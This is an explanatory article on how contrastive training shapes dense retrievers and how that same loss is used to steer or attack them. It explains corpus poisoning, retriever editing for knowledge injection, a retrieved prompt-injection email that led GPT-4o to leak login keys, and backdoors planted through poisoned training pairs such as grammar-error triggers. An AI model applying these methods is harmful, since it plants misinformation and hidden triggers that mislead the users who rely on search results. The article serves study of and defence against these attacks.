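# Contrastive learning as a means of attacking and steering dense retrieval models

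## How contrastive training teaches a retriever to rank

Dense retrieval is a method of text search in which a neural network, called a dense retriever, turns each query and passage into a list of numbers. This list is a vector called the text's embedding, and the search system ranks passages by how close their embeddings are to the query's. Web search, question answering, recommendation and chatbots that look up documents before answering all use dense retrievers. A dense retriever learns to rank from example pairs of queries and matching passages. It is trained with a contrastive loss, an objective that raises a query's score with its match relative to its scores with other passages.

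A person who can influence the example pairs, the network's weights or the documents in the collection can use the same objective to bring a chosen passage near the top of the results for chosen queries. This relies mostly on how a retriever normally works, starting with how it turns a query into a ranked list.

### From a query to a ranked list

Older search engines match words. BM25, the standard method of this kind, scores a passage by the query terms it contains, so it has trouble when a question and its answer express the same meaning in different words. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who asks who the "bad guy" in The Lord of the Rings is, when the passage with the answer describes the actor Sala Baker as playing the "villain" Sauron. The paper's system, the Dense Passage Retriever (DPR),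 addressed this mismatch, and most later retrievers use training methods derived from DPR's.

DPR is a dual encoder, which means that one network encodes queries and another encodes passages, and neither receives the other's text. Both started as copies of BERT, a pretrained language model. The question about the bad guy goes through the query encoder $E_Q$ and comes out as 768 numbers. The Sala Baker passage has gone through the passage encoder $E_P$ beforehand and is stored as another 768. The score of the pair is the dot product of the two vectors, that is, the sum of the products of their matching entries:

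$$s(q,p)=E_Q(q)^{\top}E_P(p)$$

A network that read the question and passage together could judge the match more finely, but it would have to run on every passage for each query. Karpukhin and colleagues searched 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each, cut from the English Wikipedia. Using separate encoders for questions and passages let them compute all the passage vectors once, in about 8.8 hours on eight GPUs. However, each passage then has only one vector, which is fixed before any query arrives and has to serve for every question.

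Many retrievers use cosine similarity instead of the raw dot product. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after each is scaled to length 1, so it depends only on the angle between them and always lies between −1 and 1. The two measures can rank passages differently. For example, with the query vector (0.6, 0.8), the passage vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (3, 0) have dot products of 0.96 and 1.8, so (3, 0) ranks first because it is longer. Their cosine similarities are 0.96 and 0.6, which puts (0.8, 0.6) first because its direction is closer to the query's.

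At search time, the system encodes the query and looks for the k passages with the highest scores. DPR usually sets k between 20 and 100. Comparing the query with every stored vector gives an exact answer, but large deployments often use an approximate nearest-neighbour index, which skips most of the comparisons. With such an index, DPR processed 995 questions a second, returning 100 passages for each.

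The retrieved passages then go to a second model. In DPR this was a "reader", which picked a span of text out of one passage as the answer. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives the passages along with the question and writes an answer from them. For the question about the bad guy, the language model would answer "Sauron" if the Sala Baker passage, or an equally good one, were among the k that it received. Many collections also accept additions from strangers. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) names Wikipedia and Reddit as examples. A passage ranked below k has no influence on the answer, so an attacker who adds a passage needs it to rank in the top k.

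Since 2020, large language models have begun to replace BERT-style networks as the starting point for encoders (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026, *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*). In Alibaba's Qwen3 Embedding family, for example, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025, *Qwen3 Embedding*) put a written task instruction before each query, leave documents unchanged, and take the embedding from the model's last layer at the end of the text. Their largest model produces vectors of 4,096 numbers. The search step still compares two vectors by cosine or dot product.

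### The loss and its gradient

A training example for a retriever holds a query, one passage marked as the right match for it (the positive), and some other passages that serve as wrong answers (the negatives). Let $s_+$ be the query's score with the positive and $s_1,\dots,s_n$ its scores with the negatives. The contrastive loss for this example is

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

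The fraction is a softmax, which turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The loss is small when the positive gets nearly all of the weight. This objective is usually called InfoNCE, after a 2018 paper by van den Oord and colleagues. *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) recounts that their original form compared plain dot products. Later work added the division by $\tau$, a constant called the temperature. DPR's loss has no temperature, which is the same as setting $\tau=1$.

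A temperature is almost indispensable with cosine scores, which only range from −1 to 1. Suppose a query has 255 negatives and training has gone perfectly, with the positive at cosine 1 and every negative at −1. At $\tau=1$, the positive would still hold less than 3% of the weight, because the 255 small terms add up to more than the one large term, and the loss could never approach zero. Dividing the scores by a small $\tau$ widens the differences between them and lets the loss approach zero.

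To find out what the loss does to each score, write $Z$ for the denominator, so that $L=-s_+/\tau+\log Z$, and write $P_+=e^{s_+/\tau}/Z$ and $P_j=e^{s_j/\tau}/Z$ for the softmax weights. The derivative of $\log Z$ with respect to any one score is that score's weight divided by $\tau$. Hence

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_+}=-\frac{1}{\tau}\,(1-P_+),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j}=\frac{1}{\tau}\,P_j$$

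Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the positive's score and lowers each negative's. Because the weights add up to 1, $1-P_+$ equals the sum of all the $P_j$: the upward pull on the positive is exactly as strong as the downward pushes on the negatives together. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, derived these expressions for image models and used them to work out each negative's share of the push, which is

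$$r_j=\frac{e^{s_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}e^{s_k/\tau}}$$

This share grows exponentially with the negative's score. They call the loss "hardness-aware" for that reason.

Suppose that the question about the bad guy scores 0.6 with the Sala Baker passage, which is the positive, 0.5 with a passage about the filming of the trilogy that never mentions a villain, and 0.2 with a passage about the birthplace of the 8th Dalai Lama. At a temperature of 0.1, the exponents are 6, 5 and 2, and the softmax weights are about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The gradient pushes the positive's score up with a strength of 2.79, the filming passage's score down with a strength of 2.65, and the Dalai Lama passage's score down with a strength of 0.13. The filming passage receives 95% of the downward push, about twenty times as much as the Dalai Lama passage, although its score is only 0.3 higher.

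The same three scores give very different results at other temperatures:

| Temperature | Weight of the positive (0.6) | Weight of the closer negative (0.5) | Weight of the farther negative (0.2) | Closer negative's share of the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 57% |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 95% |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.007 | about 0.000000002 | more than 99.99% |

At a temperature of 0.02, a common setting now, the farther negative has almost no effect. The total force is also small (0.33 on the positive), because a lead of 0.1 is already large at that temperature. If the filming passage had scored 0.65, ahead of the positive, the force would have been about 46. Low temperatures concentrate training on passages that outrank the marked answer or score close to it.

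Wang and Liu also examined the two extremes of temperature. As the temperature goes to zero, the loss compares the positive with only the nearest negative, and an image model they trained with this limiting loss learned nothing useful. As the temperature grows without bound, the loss pushes every negative away equally. Models trained this way did clearly worse than ordinary ones, but they became competitive once the training procedure explicitly selected close negatives. Training thus seems to need some emphasis on close negatives, whether from the temperature or from the selection of passages.

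Training changes scores only by changing the vectors. When scores are dot products, a gradient step moves the query's vector towards the positive's vector and away from the softmax-weighted average of all the candidates' vectors, and it moves the positive's vector in the direction of the query's. It does this by adjusting the weights of the encoder, which every text passes through, so an update made for one pair also shifts the embeddings of other texts with similar features. Generalisation depends on this effect. For example, training on the pair about Sauron helps with villains in other films. For the same reason, a pattern that someone has planted in a few thousand pairs can affect queries and passages that were not in those pairs.

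### Where the negatives come from

The training data supplies positives but not negatives, and a collection of millions of passages has too many candidates to score at each step. Karpukhin and colleagues solved most of this problem with in-batch negatives. Each training batch contains a set of queries and their positives, and one query's positive can serve as a negative for all the others. With B queries in a batch, one matrix multiplication yields B × B scores. The B scores on the diagonal are for matching pairs, and the rest are for mismatched pairs. A batch of 128 gives each query 127 negatives without encoding any extra passages.

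These negatives are nearly random with respect to the query, so most of them are easy, like the Dalai Lama passage in the example. *Learning Diverse Document Representations with Deep Query Interactions for Dense Retrieval* (2022) calls what they teach "topic-level discrimination". To learn more than the topic, a retriever needs hard negatives, which are wrong passages chosen because they resemble the right one. DPR used passages that BM25 ranked high for the question based on word overlap but that did not contain the answer. Karpukhin and colleagues compared several schemes on the development questions of Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia. The figures give the percentage of questions for which at least one of the top 5, 20 or 100 passages contained the answer.

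| Negatives for each question | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 random passages | 47.0 | 64.3 | 77.8 |
| 7 BM25 hard negatives | 50.0 | 63.3 | 74.8 |
| 7 in-batch negatives | 51.1 | 69.1 | 80.8 |
| 127 in-batch negatives | 55.8 | 73.0 | 83.1 |
| 127 in-batch and 128 BM25 hard negatives | 65.8 | 78.0 | 84.9 |

The last row adds one BM25 passage per question and shares it across the batch, so each of the 128 questions gets 128 BM25 passages. This raised top-5 accuracy by ten points and top-100 accuracy by less than two. Hard negatives mostly improve the ranking at the top of the list, where several passages are on the right topic. Used alone, they gave a top-100 accuracy three points lower than random passages did, though Karpukhin and colleagues considered the differences among the unshared schemes small from top-20 upwards. A second BM25 passage per question brought no further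 gain. The gradient suggests why the two sources of negatives complement each other. A batch of easy negatives produces almost no gradient once the retriever has learned topics, whereas a few close passages still produce one but cover very little of the collection.

*Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) contrasts using BM25 to find hard negatives with ANCE, a training method that selects the negatives the encoder itself places closest to the query. These negatives have the largest softmax weights by construction, but they are also the most likely to be mislabeled. *RocketQA* (2020) points out that annotators tend to miss relevant passages, so a sample from the top of a ranking will contain some that are relevant but unmarked. The loss then lowers a relevant passage's score, and the effect is stronger at a low temperature.

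Developers use score thresholds to filter out these false negatives. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which describes retrievers for page images, keeps a hard negative only if its similarity to the query, according to a separate embedding model, is below 95% of the positive's. With a positive at 0.6, the cut-off would be 0.57, so the filming passage at 0.5 would stay in. Zhang and colleagues apply a looser rule during training and drop any negative that outscores the positive by more than 0.1, which in the example would be any score above 0.7.

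Most of the 2020 recipe survives in current models. The Qwen3 loss puts each query's hard negatives and the other documents in the batch into one denominator, together with comparisons between queries and between documents. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) reports a batch size of 2,048, three hard negatives per query and a temperature of 0.02. *Giga-Embeddings* (Kolodin, Krasnoperov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same temperature but puts the two kinds of negative in separate training stages. Pre-training uses in-batch negatives with 16,384 examples per batch, while fine-tuning drops them and gives each query one positive and seven explicit negatives. In the paper's leaderboard figures, collected in August 2026, Qwen3's 8-billion-parameter model led the comparison in English and across languages. There is therefore no sign yet that separating the stages works better,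 though the models differ in too many other ways for the scores to settle it. The mix of negatives also matters for security because it changes how strongly a model learns a planted trigger, a query feature that switches on hidden behaviour.

### What the loss leaves open

In DPR's best configuration, each training step compares a query with 256 of the collection's 21 million passages, or about one in 82,000. RocketQA lists this gap between training and use among the main difficulties of dense retrieval, and larger batches narrow it without closing it. A low loss means that the positive passage scored higher than the sampled negatives. How the query scores against the rest of the collection depends on how well the model generalises, including to passages added after training, which were never included in the loss. The scores also have no absolute meaning. Adding the same constant to all of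 a query's scores leaves the loss unchanged, so a similarity of 0.6 can be a good match for one query and a poor one for another.

Within the sample, the model can lower the loss by using any feature that separates the positive from the negatives, whether that is the meaning of the text or a length, style, recurring name or spelling habit that queries and their positives happen to share. Wang and Liu illustrate how little the objective specifies with an unsupervised example. Swapping the positions of two unrelated images in the embedding space, along with their altered copies, leaves the loss unchanged, even if one arrangement groups similar images together and the other scatters them. A retriever's marked pairs do carry information about meaning, but they constrain only what they cover.

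*Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026) reports an experiment in which a training choice improved retrieval slightly but made the model much worse at handling negation. The experiment compared two ways of training on hard negatives, either giving them a separate loss term or including them in the contrastive denominator with everything else. Compared with the separate term, the shared denominator raised the share of correct items found in the top ten by 0.012. On a test with negated texts, it lowered the ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a true pair outscores a false one, by 0.182. The paper's explanation is that a hard negative in the shared denominator competes with the rest of the batch for its part of the gradient, while the separate term guarantees it a fixed push. The batches held only 16 examples, so the size of the effect may not carry over to large retrievers.

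The formula has no term for truth or authorship. Two passages that differ only in the name of the actor who played Sauron would get nearly the same vector unless some training pair made the difference matter. An encoder may still learn signs of reliability if the positives in its data share them. A positive is whatever the data set marks as one. For three of the five question sets in DPR, Karpukhin and colleagues had only questions and answers, so they used the highest BM25 result that contained the answer string as the positive, even though a passage can contain the string by accident. When they tried this on Natural Questions in place of the human-marked passages, accuracy fell by only one point. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write about 150 million training pairs, then used a similarity threshold to select about 12 million for the second stage. Nobody reads data in such quantities,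 and the loss treats a planted pair the same as any other.

Training on a small number of pairs can also change a ranking. DPR overtook BM25 on the development questions after training on 1,000 examples, because BERT already encoded much of what the task required and the contrastive loss only had to rearrange it. That result comes from training a new retriever on clean data, so it does not show how many planted pairs an attacker would need among tens of thousands of clean ones, but it makes a small number less surprising.

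### Three measures of a ranking

Studies of attacks on retrievers measure both search quality and attack success. Retrieval accuracy at k is the share of queries whose correct passage is among the top k results. nDCG@10 is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the top ten results are ordered by relevance, with less credit for relevant passages further down. Attack success rate at k (ASR@k) is the share of queries with at least one of the attacker's passages among the top k results. Zhong and colleagues used this measure, and *Whispers in Grammars* (Long, Deng and colleagues, 2024) adopted it for planted triggers.

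In this example, three queries each have one relevant passage in a collection to which an attacker has added passages. When a query has only one relevant passage, ranked $r$, its nDCG@10 is $1/\log_2(r+1)$ if $r$ is at most 10, and 0 otherwise.

| Query | Rank of the correct passage | Best rank of an attacker's passage | Correct passage in top 5 | Attacker's passage in top 5 | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
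| A | 1 | 40 | yes | no | 1.00 |
| B | 2 | 1 | yes | yes | 0.63 |
| C | 8 | 3 | no | yes | 0.32 |

Retrieval accuracy at 5 and ASR@5 are both two in three, and the mean nDCG@10 is 0.65. Query B counts as a success on both accuracy and ASR because the retriever found the right passage but ranked the attacker's passage above it.

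## What counts as attacking or steering a retriever

To compute an attack success rate, researchers must first decide which passages count as the attacker's. This is easy in an experiment, because they added those passages themselves. But outside experiments, search operators also change rankings on purpose, often by training with the same contrastive loss that attackers use. It therefore helps to define the change in ranking first, then ask when it counts as an attack.

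### Entering the top k

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems*, give the example of a user who asks a chatbot for the email address of customer support, while an attacker wants the answer to contain an address of his own. Suppose that the retriever hands five passages to the language model, with scores of 0.71, 0.68, 0.66, 0.64 and 0.61, and that the attacker's passage scores 0.55. It has no effect until it beats 0.61. In general, if $c_k(q)$ is the k-th highest score that any other passage gets for the query q, the target passage t enters the top k when

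$$s(q,t)>c_k(q)$$

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, use an equivalent condition with k set to 5.

Targeted promotion means deliberately causing this condition for a chosen passage and a chosen set of queries, when the passage answers those queries only as well as, or worse than, the passages it displaces. The definition excludes honest improvements to a page and ranking errors that nobody caused on purpose.

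An attacker who can only write documents has to raise his passage's score from 0.55, usually without knowing what score to beat, because he cannot see the rest of the collection. An attacker who can change the encoder could instead lower the score of the company's contact page from 0.61 to 0.54 and leave his own passage alone. Liu and colleagues specify, for each query, the passages to promote and the competing passages to outrank. The promoted passages may already be in the collection, in which case the attacker adds no text.

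### Query sets and kinds of access

Attacks differ in the queries they cover and in what the attacker can change. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks on a fixed list of queries known beforehand from attacks on an open set of future queries. For an open set, such as everything people might ask about a brand, the attacker's passage has to rank for wordings the attacker never tried. Of the 64 attack papers in the survey, 31 target open sets, although that count includes attacks that extract private text from a collection.

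An attacker can target every kind of query set just by adding documents. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) pairs each target query with its own poisoned document. *POISONCRAFT* (2025) groups sample queries by topic and builds documents for each topic to get a malicious link into the answers. Zhong and colleagues targeted queries in general. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Phantom, in which the added documents rank for queries that contain a trigger and stay out of the results for clean queries, without any change to the encoder.

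An attacker with access to the weights can edit a trained retriever for a list of queries, as Liu and colleagues do, or train a compromised one that responds to triggers, as in *TrojanRAG* (2024). In *Your RAG is Unfair*, Bagwe, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025) tamper with the query encoder so that it associates a demographic group with a social bias. An attacker with access only to the training pairs has to leave the training to the victim. Long and colleagues study this case.

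| Queries affected | Attacker changes training pairs | Attacker changes weights | Attacker changes documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query or a fixed list | – | Liu and colleagues | *SilentRetrieval* |
| A topic | – | Bagwe and colleagues | *POISONCRAFT* |
| Queries with a trigger | Long and colleagues | *TrojanRAG* | Phantom |
| All queries | – | – | Zhong and colleagues |

A dash means only that the table gives no example. Such attacks may well exist. The columns overlap in practice. Long and colleagues poison training pairs and then add passages to the collection, and Bagwe and colleagues add documents after the altered encoder is in use. The rows can overlap too, because an attacker's trigger can be a topic that people ask about, such as the name of a demographic group.

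### Degraded search, injected instructions and optimised pages

Some attackers want to make search worse and do not care which useless passage a user receives. In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) distinguish this aim from promoting a particular "payload document" for a given query. They call the first aim "corpus poisoning", but Tran and colleagues use that term for planting documents that lead a system to a chosen wrong answer, so readers cannot tell an attack's aim from the term alone. A practical way to tell the two aims apart is to ask whether another irrelevant passage would have served the attacker equally well. The attack by Zhong and colleagues is a borderline case, because a passage that ranks for unrelated queries necessarily spoils many of the results. Degradation attacks are designed to lower ordinary retrieval scores, but promoting a passage to rank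 5, below a correct passage at rank 1, may leave those scores unchanged.

Prompt injection acts after retrieval, on the language model. The attacker hides instructions in a text for the model to follow once the text is in its input. Chang and colleagues divide such a text into the instructions and a short prefix meant only to get the text retrieved. The retriever never returned their malicious text for natural queries on any of 11 standard search collections when it had no prefix, but an optimised prefix put it in the top five nearly every time, across eight embedding models. In one test, a single email retrieved this way led GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to send out a user's secret login keys in about 80% of trials.

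Earlier studies of prompt injection often skipped the retrieval step, for example by having the user ask the model to respond to the "latest email", which was the malicious one. Other attacks only need to get a passage retrieved. If the passage contains a false support address, the language model will repeat it without being instructed to. Success rates from the two kinds of study therefore measure different things. *SilentRetrieval* counts a success when the attacker's answer appears in the generated text, or when GPT-4 judges that the text endorses it. ASR@k measures how often the passage appears in the results, regardless of what the model then writes.

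Search-engine optimisation is the oldest of the three, and targeted promotion overlaps with it. Bigdeli and colleagues recall that early spammers repeated search terms to inflate a page's score, until simple filters caught them. They treat manipulative, or "black-hat", optimisation as one use of the attacks they study. *SilentRetrieval* likewise describes GASLITE, an attack that promotes passages for queries about a chosen concept, as "SEO-style". Rewriting a page to answer a common question more clearly is also optimisation, but it is not targeted promotion, because the page has become a better answer. An optimised page also normally has to make sense to visitors, whereas corpus poisoning generally gives little priority to whether anyone can use the retrieved document, as *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks* (2025) points out. Readability starts to matter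 to attackers once a defender filters out unreadable text.

### Correcting bias with the same loss

Operators often steer retrievers. A law library might train its retriever on lawyers' questions, with statutes and judgments as positives. After training, the query "consideration" would bring up passages on contracts, where the word means what each side gives in exchange rather than thoughtfulness. Developers can also train a retriever to follow instructions by making the same passage a positive for a query under one instruction and a negative under another. The user then steers the ranking by writing the instruction.

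Correcting bias comes closer to the definition of targeted promotion. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) wanted RAG systems to name women as often as men and to choose conservative answers as often as liberal ones. They used 172 training and 145 test questions about people, such as "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records?", that have many correct answers. Another 600 training and 200 test questions concern political controversies, and each has a liberal and a conservative answer. A text scores +1 if it concerns a woman or expresses a conservative view, −1 if it concerns a man or expresses a liberal view, and 0 if it does neither or both. A retriever's bias is the average score of its top passage over all the questions.

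The retriever, GTE-base, has 109 million parameters and started at −0.25 on gender. If every top passage had concerned exactly one sex, that would be five passages about men for every three about women. On politics it started at −0.43. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned it with a contrastive loss. For gender, the positives were passages about women and the negatives were passages about men. For politics, the positives were passages with conservative views and the negatives were passages with liberal views. They did this 60 times per task, varying the learning rate, the training length and the limit on how far the weights could move. Some runs changed only the last one to four layers, and others averaged the new weights with the old ones.

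From each set of 60 they picked 20 retrievers that covered the whole range of bias and connected them to six language models, which made 240 RAG systems. In all six models, the bias of the answers followed the bias of the retriever in a straight line:

$$R_b=s\cdot E_b+L_b+\epsilon$$

Here $R_b$ is the bias of the system's answers, $E_b$ is that of the retriever, and $L_b$ is that of the language model without retrieval. The slope $s$ is how strongly the language model responds to the retrieved passage, and $\epsilon$ covers other influences, such as poor-quality passages. The answers are balanced where the line crosses zero. The table gives this point for some of the models, and the retriever's nDCG@1 at that point on BEIR, a benchmark of search collections from many fields. The original retriever scored 0.526.

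| Language model and task | Bias of answers with the original retriever | Retriever bias that balances the answers | nDCG@1 at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 405B, gender | −0.64 | 0.32 | 0.528 |
| Mistral 7B, gender | −0.66 | 0.38 | 0.519 |
| Llama 405B, politics | −0.47 | 0.04 | 0.513 |
| Llama 8B, politics | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.481 |
| Mistral 7B, politics | −0.52 | 0.53 | 0.486 |
| Gemma 27B, politics | −0.02 | −0.22 | 0.526 |

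In most cases, the answers became balanced only when the retriever was biased in the opposite direction to the language model. A retriever thousands of times smaller shifted the answers of even the 405-billion-parameter Llama model. Kim and colleagues call the loss in search quality minimal. That is fair for gender, where the largest drop was 0.007, but generous for politics, where the retriever that balanced Llama 8B lost 0.045, about 9% of its score.

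A correction that works for one language model can also create a bias in another. For Llama 405B, moving the retriever's bias from −0.43 to 0.04 shifted the bias of the political answers by about the same amount, from −0.47 to zero. If this relationship stays linear beyond that range, the retriever that balances Mistral would shift Llama 405B's answers to about +0.49, slightly more biased than they were originally and in the opposite direction. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot choose the right retriever without testing it in a comparable system, and that they could not balance some further models. They also studied only two groups at a time. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) supports their broader point that retrieval can dampen or amplify a language model's bias, depending on the biases of the retriever, the collection and the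 model.

When passages about Simone Biles and a male athlete answer a question equally well, this training makes the retriever rank the one about Biles higher. This is promotion as defined above, but of a class of passages instead of a single one. Bagwe and colleagues also change which associations a retriever brings up for questions about a social group, but they do so to strengthen a prejudice, and they report that standard fairness evaluations do not detect the change. An attack method can also serve a good purpose. If Liu and colleagues' "malicious" and "benign" labels were swapped, the same procedure would push misinformation down.

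### A shop, a library and a supplier

Three hypothetical operators each fine-tune a retriever. An online shop uses its own brand's products as positives and rival products as negatives, for queries that either would satisfy. A law library trains its retriever on legal questions. A supplier secretly trains a retriever to favour one manufacturer's leaflets when people ask about heart medicines, then publishes it for free. Most people would accept the library, object to the supplier and want to know more about the shop, but it is hard to find one criterion that produces all three judgements.

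Judged by relevance, the library's change is acceptable, at least for lawyers. A member of the public who types "consideration" and wants advice on manners would get worse results than before, so the judgement depends on whose needs count. Relevance is little help in judging the shop if its kettle is as good as the rival's. Any ranking has to put one of two equally good items first, and the choice has consequences. *Towards Fair RAG* (2024) found that fairer rankings also led to more even credit for sources in the generated answers. Even the attacker's passage with the false support address is exactly on topic and answers the question directly, so an assessor who does not check the address would rate it highly.

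Disclosure helps in the shop's case, because a label such as "our own brand" turns a hidden preference into ordinary advertising. But the library does nothing wrong if it never announces its retraining, and disclosing his method does not excuse a spammer. Disclosure can also fail to reach the people it should protect. The supplier might mention the preference in the model's documentation, which a hospital's patients would never read, even if its engineers could.

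Authority over the system distinguishes the library from an intruder. By that test the shop is not an attacker either, because it has every right to change its own software. Yet Liu and colleagues list a platform that promotes selected items through its own retriever among the uses of their attack. The victims there are the customers, who rely on the ranking but own no part of the system. Authority is also hard to infer from access. A person who plants a passage in Wikipedia uses a permission everyone has, but for a purpose the site does not allow. The supplier had full authority over the weights until someone else downloaded them.

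An evaluator can measure the effect on other queries objectively, but used alone, this criterion can make a well-made backdoor look safer than an honest adaptation to law. The library's retraining is meant to change the rankings for almost every legal query, and some of Kim and colleagues' corrections made search worse in general. A careful attacker keeps such effects small to avoid notice. Long and colleagues want clean queries to behave normally, and Liu and colleagues add a repair stage that restores the rankings for queries outside their list.

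A better test combines authority and disclosure. Targeted promotion is then an attack when the person responsible lacks the operator's permission for that purpose, or hides the preference from people who rely on the ranking and would object if they knew. The supplier fails both parts. The shop fails the second until it labels its own products, and the library's change is not promotion for the readers it serves. Undisclosed bias correction remains hard to classify. An operator who balances the sexes in a list of athletes without saying so probably deceives nobody, but one who shifts political answers, even towards the centre, makes a choice many users would want to know about. Kim and colleagues note that users find such a skew hard to recognise when every answer is factually correct.

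## Triggers planted through poisoned training pairs

A person who can write some of a retriever's training pairs can plant a trigger in it without access to the model. Researchers first measured how few pairs this takes on models that match images with text, which use the same kind of contrastive loss.

### False captions in image-text models

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and another for captions. In training, an image's own caption is the positive and the other captions in the batch are the negatives. To classify a photo, CLIP compares it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest, so it ranks captions for an image much as a retriever ranks passages for a query. Its training pairs come from the web, and nobody reviews them by hand.

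Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, added false pairs to Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3 million captioned images, and trained copies of CLIP on the result. In their simpler attack, they tried to make the model misclassify one particular photo, for example as a basketball, by pairing it with real captions that contained that word. Three such pairs among the 3 million made the model choose the attacker's label, out of 1,000 possible labels, in 40% of trials.

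To plant a backdoor, the attacker put the same small checkerboard patch on many different photos and gave them all captions for one label. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the data, the model gave new photos with the patch the attacker's label about half of the time. The patch drew photos together in the embedding space, where two photos with the patch had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for two ordinary photos. None of the poisoned models did significantly worse on ordinary images.

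The loss can bring a photo and a caption together by moving either vector, but an attacker who wants to control the photo needs the photo's vector to move. These attacks therefore pair the photo with many different captions, which makes moving its vector easier than moving all of theirs. Carlini and Terzis focused on the image encoder but confirmed that the text encoder is also vulnerable.

Carlini and Terzis stressed how low these poisoning rates were. Earlier backdoor attacks on image classifiers that left the labels correct had needed to poison about 1% of the training data. For CLIP's training set, that would mean altering a million images, which they call unrealistic. Later studies reported higher success rates. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports that attacks on single images succeeded 93.75% of the time against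 an undefended CLIP and backdoors 78% of the time, and that a modified training procedure cut these rates to 12.5% and 0%. In *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), Yao and colleagues poisoned the captions instead of the images. They got past that defence and two others, and reported success rates of up to 95.83% for targeted poisoning and 98.68% for backdoors.

### True pairs with matching errors

A curator who looked at one of Carlini and Terzis's pairs would see a caption about basketball under a photo of something else. Long, Deng and colleagues found a way to poison a text retriever without any false pairs. They posted the work in 2024 as *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Passage Retrievers for Disseminating Misinformation* and revised it in 2025 as *Whispers in Grammars*. The revision adds a second retriever and several checks, but the main attack success rates are the same.

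Their attacker adds grammar errors to both the query and its correct passage in some training pairs. The passage still answers the query, and the pair stays marked as a match. Security researchers call this clean-label poisoning because the attacker changes an example's text but leaves its label true. In a retriever's training data, the label is the pairing itself, so a reviewer who checks whether each passage answers its query would approve every poisoned pair, though they might question the grammar.

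The victim then trains a retriever on the mixture of clean and poisoned pairs. The attacker does not need to know which model the victim trains or how. Later, the attacker adds passages with the same kinds of errors, on any topic, to the collection that the retriever searches. In the paper's example, a correctly typed question about the height of the actor who plays Hagrid in the Harry Potter films retrieves a passage about the series, but the same question with two small mistakes retrieves an advertisement for a skirt.

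In most backdoor attacks on text classifiers, only the attacker knows the trigger and has to insert it himself. Long and colleagues wanted ordinary users to set it off by accident, so that the attacker's passages would reach many people. The trigger had to be common, but not so common that the operator would notice the results. They used grammatical errors, which they took from NUCLE, a collection of about 59,800 sentences from student essays in which annotators had marked 27 types of mistake. From these they built a table of 1,037 replacements, such as one article for another or a singular noun for a plural, and applied each replacement about as often as the students had made it. They set the error rate to 10%, or roughly one mistake in a ten-word question.

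### Why the loss matches error with error

The contrastive loss has no term for grammar, so the effect of these pairs may look surprising. A simplified model of the score shows how it comes about. Suppose that the score consists of one part for meaning and another for errors:

$$s(q,p)=m(q,p)+a\,e(q)\,e(p)$$

Here $m(q,p)$ measures how well the passage fits the query's meaning, and $e$ is 1 for a text with errors and 0 for a text without them. The number $a$, which starts at or near zero, is the bonus that a passage with errors receives when the query has errors too. A dual encoder can represent this bonus in one of its 768 vector entries. If both encoders set that entry to $\sqrt{a}$ for a text with errors and to 0 for any other text, the entry adds $a$ to the dot product when both texts have errors and 0 otherwise.

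Combining this score with the gradient of the contrastive loss gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}=-\frac{1}{\tau}\,e(q)\,\bigl(e(p_+)-W\bigr)$$

where $p_+$ is the positive and $W$ is the total softmax weight of all the candidate passages with errors, including the positive if it has any. For a poisoned pair, $e(q)$ and $e(p_+)$ are both 1, so the derivative is $-(1-W)/\tau$. This is negative as long as any error-free passage still holds some of the weight, so training makes $a$ grow.

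In the earlier "bad guy" example, at a temperature of 0.1, $W$ is 0.72 if the question and its positive contain errors and the other two passages do not. The upward pull on $a$ is then 2.79, the same as the pull on the positive's meaning score. The loss strengthens the match between errors as much as the match in meaning, since both would raise the score of the marked passage.

For a clean query, $e(q)$ is 0 and the derivative vanishes. In this simple model, clean training pairs don't reduce the bonus and clean queries never receive it, so ordinary search results stay the same. The formula also indicates why the attacker has to alter both texts. If only the queries contained errors, $e(p_+)$ would be 0, the derivative would be $W/\tau$, and training would lower $a$. The retriever would then learn what an honest developer would want it to learn, which is to match questions that contain errors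 with well-written passages.

This works only if many of the wrong passages are free of errors, as they are in DPR's usual set-up. With a fifth of the pairs poisoned, about 25 of a query's 127 in-batch negatives contain errors. The 128 hard negatives from BM25 come almost entirely from clean text. About one wrong passage in ten therefore contains errors, while the right passage for a poisoned query always does. The pull on $a$ weakens as more of the wrong passages contain errors, so the choice of negatives strongly affects the trigger's strength.

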